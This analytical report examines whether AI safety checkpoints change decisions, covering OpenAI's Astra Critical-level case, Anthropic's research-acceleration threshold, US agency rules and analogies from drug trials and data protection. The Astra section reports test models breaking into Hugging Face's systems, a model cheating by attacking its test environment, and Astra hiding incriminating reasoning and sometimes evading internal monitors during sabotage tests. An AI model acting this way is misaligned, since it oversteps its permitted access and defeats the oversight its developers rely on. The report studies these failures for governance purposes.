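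OpenAI's response shows how much freedom this gives developers. In May 2026, the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the code and a Californian law. This document is separate from the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) says remains the foundation of its approach. OpenAI now estimates probability and severity for three of the four dangers, and is still developing a method for manipulation. But the new document's upper two tiers for cyberattacks and biological weapons repeat the High and Critical thresholds almost word for word, and it gives no figure for an acceptable probability.

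The newer document uses a much lower severity threshold. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The accident that killed 500 people would count, though it falls below the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm.

### Safety margins

The code also requires a safety margin below the limit. The margin must account for abilities that improve after the assessment, tests that don't bring out everything a model can do, and safeguards that people get around.

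Suppose a developer sets a threshold at 50% success on one type of hacking task, and a new model completes 38 of 100 test tasks. With so few tasks, the model's true success rate could be about 9.5 percentage points higher than its score. If better tools usually add another ten points within a year of release, the model could reach 57.5% and cross the threshold, even though it scored 12 points below it. To allow for both effects, the developer would have to start treating models as dangerous at a score of about 30%, which is 20 points below the threshold.

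OpenAI uses a margin of this kind but does not state its size. It has treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule out that they had reached it, even without direct evidence that they had. This rule is cautious if the tests are good at ruling out dangers. It is harder to apply to the safeguards, because OpenAI would also need to know how far a plausible failure would leave it below the "sufficiently minimize" standard.

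### Reassessment under the code

The code requires developers to run light evaluations throughout a model's life at trigger points they choose, such as a date, a certain amount of training or a wider group of users. They must also complete a full assessment before release. They put the results in a Model Report, which should normally reach the EU's AI Office by the day of release. In some cases, developers can deliver the full report up to 15 working days later if they provide an interim one on time.

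After release, the developer must update the report if it has reason to believe that its justification for accepting the risk no longer holds. OpenAI's examples are further training, new connections to its other systems and a serious incident. If the developer is changing the model itself, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. The duty to update is broader than the rule on substantial modifications of high-risk systems, because new patterns of use can also require an update.

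For its most capable models, a developer must update the report at least every six months, unless the model's abilities haven't materially changed or the developer will release a more capable model within a month. The first exception could be a problem for managing cyberattack risk, since criminals may learn to use an unchanged model much better in six months. The general duty to update would still apply, but only if the developer noticed that criminals were using the model better.

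### How reviewers graded the frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues published their review of twelve developers' frameworks, which they scored on 65 criteria in four areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so developers could improve considerably without new methods.

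Nearly all the companies left their risk tolerance vague, did not specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, and did not search systematically for unknown risks. OpenAI's rule for Critical models comes close to a threshold for pausing, but the company writes the standard for ending the pause and decides whether it has met that standard.

The scores measure what companies have written down, and a company might act more or less carefully than its policy requires. They also depend on the reviewers' view of good practice, which comes from industries with long accident records. Murray, one of the reviewers, also worked on the numerical models of cyberattacks, so the criteria's emphasis on numbers is unsurprising. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since replaced the policy editions in use at the time. Anthropic's new reports would probably earn credit for analysing residual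 risk, but its current policy still has no numerical limit.

### The argument over risk limits

A numerical limit would let outsiders check whether a developer had met a standard like "sufficiently minimize." Suppose a regulator allowed the publicly available hacking model to cause an expected $50 million in damage a year. Without safeguards, the expected damage is $500 million, so the safeguards would have to stop 90% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. A release to the 1,000 specialists would already be within the limit. The regulator could also set one limit for the whole industry, so that five developers could not each add a little more risk.

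The developers mainly object that nobody knows the inputs well enough. With 100 attackers instead of 1,000, the model would meet the limit without safeguards, but with 10,000, the safeguards would have to stop 99% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. The cybersecurity experts also disagreed most about this kind of quantity. A company that wanted to release the model could choose a low estimate, and nobody could prove it wrong beforehand.

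There is good reason not to let one uncertain number decide a release, but setting capability thresholds still requires guessing how likely harm is. OpenAI puts help for novices at the High level because it expects such help to make attacks with biological or chemical weapons significantly more likely and more frequent. OpenAI is judging how many people would try and how often they would succeed, but its framework has no figures for either.

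Anthropic's objection about competition explains why one company might refuse to bind itself, but it doesn't apply to a limit that binds every developer. Anthropic would prefer outside bodies to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

Developers could use the risk estimate earlier, to set the thresholds and safeguard targets. In the hacking example, before seeing any test results, a cautious developer would plan for 10,000 attackers and require its safeguards to stop 99% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. The release decision would then depend on something testers can measure, though they would have to count the attackers who eventually get through, not the single attempts that a filter blocks.

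## Evidence on whether checkpoints change decisions

A developer could follow every rule in its safety framework and still release the same models on the same dates as it would have without the framework. Finding out whether a checkpoint changes decisions requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, and organisations rarely keep records that allow this.

### The standard of proof

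Suppose the council's staff assess all 40 AI systems proposed in a year, and the directors stop six. The council could truthfully report full compliance and a 15% refusal rate. But if four of the six projects had run out of money and would have ended anyway, the checkpoint changed the outcome for only two, or 5% of the 40.

The same figures can also understate the effect. If three other teams removed a risky feature because they expected a director to object, the checkpoint made their systems safer, but the minutes would show three routine approvals. Some teams may never have proposed a system because they expected it to fail the review. The number of completed assessments doesn't capture these effects, since it would be 40 whether the reviews had changed every decision or none.

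A randomised trial would be the most reliable test. The council could randomly assign half of its lower-risk proposals to a full review and leave the rest to their usual managers. If the full review stopped 15% of projects and the managers stopped 5%, the council would need about 140 proposals in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 40 proposals a year, that would take seven years. A frontier developer releases too few models to run such a trial, and letting a possibly dangerous model skip the review at random would be reckless.

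In a quicker method, the decision-maker writes down, before seeing the test results, whether they would release the system that day and on what conditions. If the housing director writes "yes" and then refuses after reading the results, the results probably changed the decision. This method misses any effect on earlier design choices, but it takes five minutes and works for a single release.

Without a trial or a note of this kind, outsiders must rely on dated records. These records are more convincing if the organisation made a substantial sacrifice soon after the checkpoint required it, and if nothing else explains the action. Evidence that a checkpoint changes decisions is strong if it compares similar projects with and without one, and moderate if it is such a record. Written rules, counts of forms and an organisation's unsupported account of its own motives are weak evidence.

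Even strong evidence that a checkpoint changed a decision does not show that the decision improved. For example, a checkpoint that stops safe systems as often as unsafe ones changes decisions but can do more harm than good, as the earlier calculation of a test's value showed.

### OpenAI's Astra model

The best-documented case at a frontier developer is that of Astra, the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level of its Preparedness Framework. These are the main dates, all in 2026:

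| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability, and paused internal Astra work that did not meet new security controls |
| 18 August | still had its largest planned training run on hold, and announced a revision of the framework |
| 28 August | restarted the large run |
| 1 September | confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level, and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
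| 3 September | released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with tighter limits on advanced cybersecurity work |

OpenAI acted quickly at first. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the tests that caused concern took place over a few days, and staff reached their conclusion the night before the announcement. The new controls included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for Astra's weights. Monitoring software also began checking the model's actions and written reasoning during training and testing so that staff could interrupt anything risky.

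Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI then built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led tests, it built a complete attack that broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer. GPT-5.6 had not managed a complete attack in its own browser tests.

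OpenAI announced the main internal restrictions before it confirmed the Critical level, and it restarted the large run four days before the confirmation. The most important rule was therefore that OpenAI treats a model as past a threshold unless it can rule this out. If the company had waited for confirmation, the paused work could have continued under the old controls for another 25 days.

### Separating the threshold from the security incident

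Earlier that summer, OpenAI models under test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved, but the breach gave OpenAI a second reason to tighten security at almost the same time.

News reports often treated the pauses as one event. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the episode as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety, and quotes the company as saying that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But in its September account, OpenAI dated the two-week training pause from the Hugging Face incident and said it used the time to harden its training systems. That pause is therefore poor evidence that the threshold changed decisions, although the two-week figure is the one people are most likely to remember.

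Going by the company's own statements, the causes divide roughly as follows:

| Action | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Two-week pause in some frontier training | the incident |
| Pause in Astra work that did not meet the new controls | the threshold |
| Monitoring of all Astra use with tools, from 7 August | the threshold |
| Hold on the largest training run until 28 August | both |
| Revision of the framework | both |
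| Limits on advanced cyber work at release | mainly the threshold |

The threshold's clearest effect was on monitoring. OpenAI already required monitoring whenever it used tools in training or testing a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Once it decided that Astra might be at the Critical level, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. The change applied only to Astra and took effect on the day of the announcement. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers.

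If the monitoring software detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The hold on the large run is harder to attribute. OpenAI gave both the incident and the threshold as reasons for slowing down, and either alone might have led it to hold the run until its training systems were more secure. If so, removing just one would not have changed the decision. Comparing what happened with what would have happened without the threshold would then show no effect, even though the threshold would have been enough to delay the run by itself.

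It is also impossible to calculate how long the threshold delayed the release. Twenty-seven days passed between the first announcement and the launch, but OpenAI would have needed some of that time for ordinary testing. The timing of the release was unclear even before the slowdown, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), so there is no original date to compare with.

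Political pressure is another possible cause of the delay. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay the model, which suggests that nobody ordered the delay. But the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, and OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Even without a framework, the company had good reason to expect questions about a more dangerous model.

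### Whether the checkpoint could have stopped the release

The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has set a standard for safeguards. In August the company stopped only the work that did not meet its new controls and continued smaller-scale training. This was defensible if the controls counted as the standard. But OpenAI wrote the controls during the episode, decided which work met them and judged them good enough.

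OpenAI also announced a revision of the framework while Astra was still under review. Changing a rule during the first case it governs makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether the company has met the rule or replaced it. There is no sign that OpenAI loosened its requirements so that Astra would pass. The announced changes would add safeguards during training, and OpenAI used the existing version to decide on Astra. Anthropic also changes its rules often. Its policy page lists three new versions that took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026.

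OpenAI had evidence that its safeguards had improved. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks in tests designed to get round its restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other software also checks for misuse. OpenAI also gave both models very hard or impossible hacking tasks in a simulated setting where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI modelled this test on the Hugging Face incident, so it is good evidence about a repeat of that failure but weaker evidence about other kinds.

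However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to carry out certain acts of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. Monitoring was one of the main safeguards that OpenAI had just extended because of Astra, but it was less reliable for Astra than for the earlier model.

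This also makes some of the good results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have misbehaved half as often, but if the flags depended partly on its written reasoning, some of the difference could be because its misbehaviour was harder to detect.

OpenAI released Astra because other tests showed that the model was much less likely to break security rules, and OpenAI also added monitoring to all outside use with tools. That is a reasonable argument, but the company had not published what results would have stopped the release. Without such a criterion, nobody can tell whether Astra passed by a wide margin or whether OpenAI would have released it with somewhat worse results.

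*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this and said that its leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are responsible for separate subjects.

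Under this arrangement, separate specialists may each find their own risk acceptable while nobody adds the risks together. But OpenAI flagged Astra about a week after the supposed reorganisation, so the change evidently did not stop the company from noticing a dangerous ability. The report is weak evidence that the checkpoint worked either well or badly.

There is moderate evidence that the threshold changed OpenAI's internal security and the terms of Astra's release. The same process produced at least one lasting change, an alignment evaluation that can now block a model before OpenAI staff start using it. The evidence that the threshold delayed the release is weak, and the case does not show whether the threshold could have prevented a release.

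### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's case is about whether a company recognises that it has reached a threshold. Its policy sets a threshold at the point where AI progress reaches double its normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. In its public risk report in August 2026, the company said AI was speeding up its work, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

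The private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the report's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. At that rate, a year's work produces 1.97 years of normal progress, about 11 days short of the two years needed to meet the threshold.

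In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold by then and that the public report understated the acceleration. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed it.

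"Less than two" was therefore a defensible reading of the evidence, but it was a poor summary because a reader would reasonably have concluded that the company was some distance from the threshold. Under OpenAI's rule for doubtful cases, the same figures would have counted as crossing the threshold, because nobody could rule out that it had been crossed.

The distinction matters because, under Anthropic's policy, crossing the threshold brings in extra safeguards and can make an outside review compulsory. If the company had treated the threshold as crossed in mid-July, these duties would have begun almost four months earlier. But it had already given METR unusual access to its internal data, so the lack of a duty did not prevent a review in this case.

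Better measurement would not necessarily have settled the question. In its wider study, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 around this estimate. A threshold of 2 is well inside that range, so whether Anthropic crossed it depends on how the policy treats uncertainty. METR's staff interpreted the evidence differently. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, concluded from the study and the policy's text that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. However, Cotra was judging the position in the autumn, which may explain part of the difference from the view about July.

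Outsiders cannot settle the matter either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. The concern is legitimate, since publishing a method for faster research could increase the danger that the threshold is meant to control. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, which is much better than publishing nothing, but readers have to trust its judgement.

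### How Anthropic came to declare the threshold met

The company announced its change of position in documents for investors. Zinner compared three versions of its prospectus, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public:

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position on faster research |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | first prospectus | the company might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
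| 2 November | first amendment | it had failed to notice one in time before, and might "imminently" meet the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's two reports | the threshold may already have been crossed by July |
| 9 November | safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2 | that model had probably not met the threshold |
| 10 November | second amendment | the company had met the threshold, based on expected progress |

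The last two documents are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other about the company's overall rate of progress. The policy sensibly counts an expected doubling, because by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is already finished, and a company that waited for proof would always add its safeguards late. But a forecast is harder to check. Zinner notes that the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

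METR's review may have helped prompt the declaration, which came five days after its reports. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential details, so it presumably saw the conclusions before publication, and perhaps before the first amendment. But the company was also preparing to sell shares, and a misleading prospectus can lead to lawsuits. New internal data could also have changed its view. The timing is moderate evidence that outside review and legal liability made the company's public statements more accurate, but it doesn't show how much each contributed.

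An earlier review, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, examined Anthropic's February report. It objected that answers to surveys like Anthropic's were hard to calibrate, and that the argument overlooked the danger of much faster research before full automation. METR wrote one review of the report as it stood in April and another that allowed for changes it expected Anthropic to make. The August report did estimate the acceleration, although METR's criticism may not have been the reason. As in the previous case, the visible effect of the review was on what the company wrote about its models.

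The more important question is whether the declaration changed what Anthropic built. On 10 November the company was still "evaluating the implications". On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that Anthropic would start the main training run for its next model in January instead of November, to allow at least six more weeks to improve its security. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) quotes these details from TechCrunch. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up.

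These actions were costly, came soon after the declaration, and fit the policy, under which Anthropic promises to delay its work in some circumstances if it clearly leads the industry. But the policy may not explain the actions, because a company that wants new laws has a reason to follow them early, whether or not it has reached a threshold. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for such laws and has a section on voluntary steps that Anthropic has taken towards them. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the essay as the second part of Amodei's September call for a slowdown.

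The evidence that the threshold caused the delay is therefore weak. A dated internal record would make it much stronger, such as a note showing that the training run had been due to start in November until the company made its determination.

### US federal agencies

Governments use far more AI systems than a frontier developer releases, so they could produce better statistics. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. A model that decides who qualifies for a federal benefit would clearly be high-impact.

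Before using a high-impact AI system, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment. It must then monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer a way to appeal, and take account of feedback from users and the public. Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to apply these practices to their existing systems. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The officer can waive a practice that would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work, and must report the waiver to OMB.

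On paper, this is one of the firmest checkpoints in government because it has a deadline, a named decision-maker and a default of stopping. As with the Canadian assessments, though, the number of completed forms would be weak evidence of whether decisions changed.

The American rules allow four outcomes that a simple compliance rate would mix together. Suppose an agency starts with 100 high-impact systems. By the deadline, 70 comply, 15 have waivers, and the agency has switched off five and reclassified the other ten as not high-impact. It could report that 70 of its 85 remaining high-impact systems, or 82%, comply. If it had also reclassified ten of the systems with waivers, the rate would have risen to 93% without the agency testing or changing any system.

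| Outcome | What an auditor would need to know |
|---|---|
| Complies | whether the agency changed the system or only documented it |
| Has a waiver | which practice the agency skipped, and what the risk is without it |
| Stopped | whether the agency would have retired the system anyway |
| Reclassified | whether its use changed or only its description |

The most useful evidence would be a count of the systems that agencies switched off or altered because of a failed test. Public inventories can show that a system has disappeared from one year to the next, but that can also happen because a contract ended or two offices merged. An auditor could determine the reasons for a sample of systems by reading the test results and the emails from the weeks before each decision. Until someone does this, the memorandum is only weak evidence that it has changed agencies' decisions, although it is good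 evidence of what they must do.

### Product development and drug trials

Studies of product development go back further, and the clearest numbers come from medicines. *Clinical development success rates for investigational drugs* (Hay et al., 2014) followed thousands of drugs through the stages of human testing. In each phase, a company has to decide whether the results justify the next, more expensive one, and at the end a regulator decides whether the company may sell the drug.

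| Stage | Share that went on |
|---|---|
| Phase 1, mainly safety | 64.5% |
| Phase 2, first evidence that the drug works | 32.4% |
| Phase 3, large trials | 60.1% |
| Application to the regulator | 83.2% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives a 10.4% chance that a drug entering human trials will reach the market for a given disease. Drug companies therefore often stop projects, including ones that have already cost a great deal. The most selective stage is the one that first shows whether the drug works, which comes well before the regulator's decision.

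These figures are strong evidence that projects in a staged system can end at a high rate, but only moderate evidence that the stages are the cause. Even without formal phases, a company would not want to keep paying for a drug that plainly didn't work, and some projects end for commercial reasons. Drug development also has features that most AI projects lack, such as trials that measure the outcome directly and a regulator that can refuse a licence. An AI checkpoint without these features could easily stop far fewer projects.

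Experiments can isolate the effect of the decision procedure. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) studied people deciding whether to continue with a failing new product. Many stayed committed to it despite bad results, but this was less likely when a stopping rule was fixed in advance or a new person made the decision.

This is the best evidence that a good checkpoint has criteria set before anyone sees the results and a decider who did not start the project. It is strong evidence about choices in an experiment, since the researchers could compare groups that differed only in how they decided. It is weaker evidence about AI releases, where the decider may also want to please a chief executive and the stopping rule may be as vague as "sufficiently minimize". Losing money also differs from harming other people, because a manager has a personal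 reason to stop a product that loses money but may have none to stop a profitable one that hurts residents.

### Data protection assessments

The data protection impact assessment is a legal checkpoint that covers many AI systems. European and British law require an organisation to carry one out before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. The assessment describes the planned use, its necessity, the risks and the safeguards. If a high risk remains, the organisation must consult the regulator before it starts.

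Completing an assessment does not necessarily prevent unlawful use of a system. South Wales Police assessed its live facial recognition system, which compared faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. The force used the system about 50 times between 2017 and 2019. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled, in a case brought by Ed Bridges, a member of the public, that this use had been unlawful and that the assessment was deficient. A count of completed assessments would have shown the force as compliant throughout.

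The second case concerned My AI, a chatbot that the social media company Snap added to its Snapchat app in 2023. That October, the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, issued a preliminary enforcement notice because it thought Snap might not have properly assessed the risks, particularly to children. Snap did a more thorough assessment, and the regulator closed the case in May 2024. The chatbot remained available during the investigation. The regulator's intervention clearly led to a better assessment, which is moderate evidence that enforcement changes how carefully companies assess risk. The case is much weaker evidence that enforcement changes release decisions, because Snap had already released the chatbot.

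Both cases became public because something went wrong. Assessments that led a team to collect less data or abandon a plan would rarely become public, so these examples probably make the process look less effective than it is. A fair study would take a random sample of assessments, including early drafts, and check whether the systems changed between the first draft and the last, or whether edits only made the same system sound safer.

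### Company reviews

Some technology companies have internal committees that review sensitive uses of AI. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) says that its sensitive uses team had received more than 900 cases since 2019, about 300 of them in 2023. This shows that employees use the process and that its workload is growing. The count is weak evidence that the reviews change decisions, because a referral could end in a refusal, a redesign or an approval with no changes.

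Individual cases are more informative. Reuters reported in 2021 that Google had spent weeks discussing the ethics of an AI system to help a financial firm decide whom to lend money to, and then turned down the work. It also reported that Google had blocked new features for analysing emotions, Microsoft had restricted software that could mimic people's voices, and IBM had rejected a client's request for an advanced facial recognition system.

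Each refusal meant giving up possible income, which makes it more credible than a statement of principles. But companies choose which refusals to discuss with reporters, and fear of bad publicity might have led them to the same decisions without a committee. The cases are moderate evidence that companies sometimes refuse uses after an ethical review, but weak evidence of how often they do.

A company could improve on this without revealing any client's name. Each year, it could publish how many proposals its reviewers received, approved unchanged, altered and refused, and how often an executive overruled the reviewers. If reviewers recorded the original proposal before discussing it, an outside auditor could check whether a sample of the alterations reduced a risk or only changed the wording.
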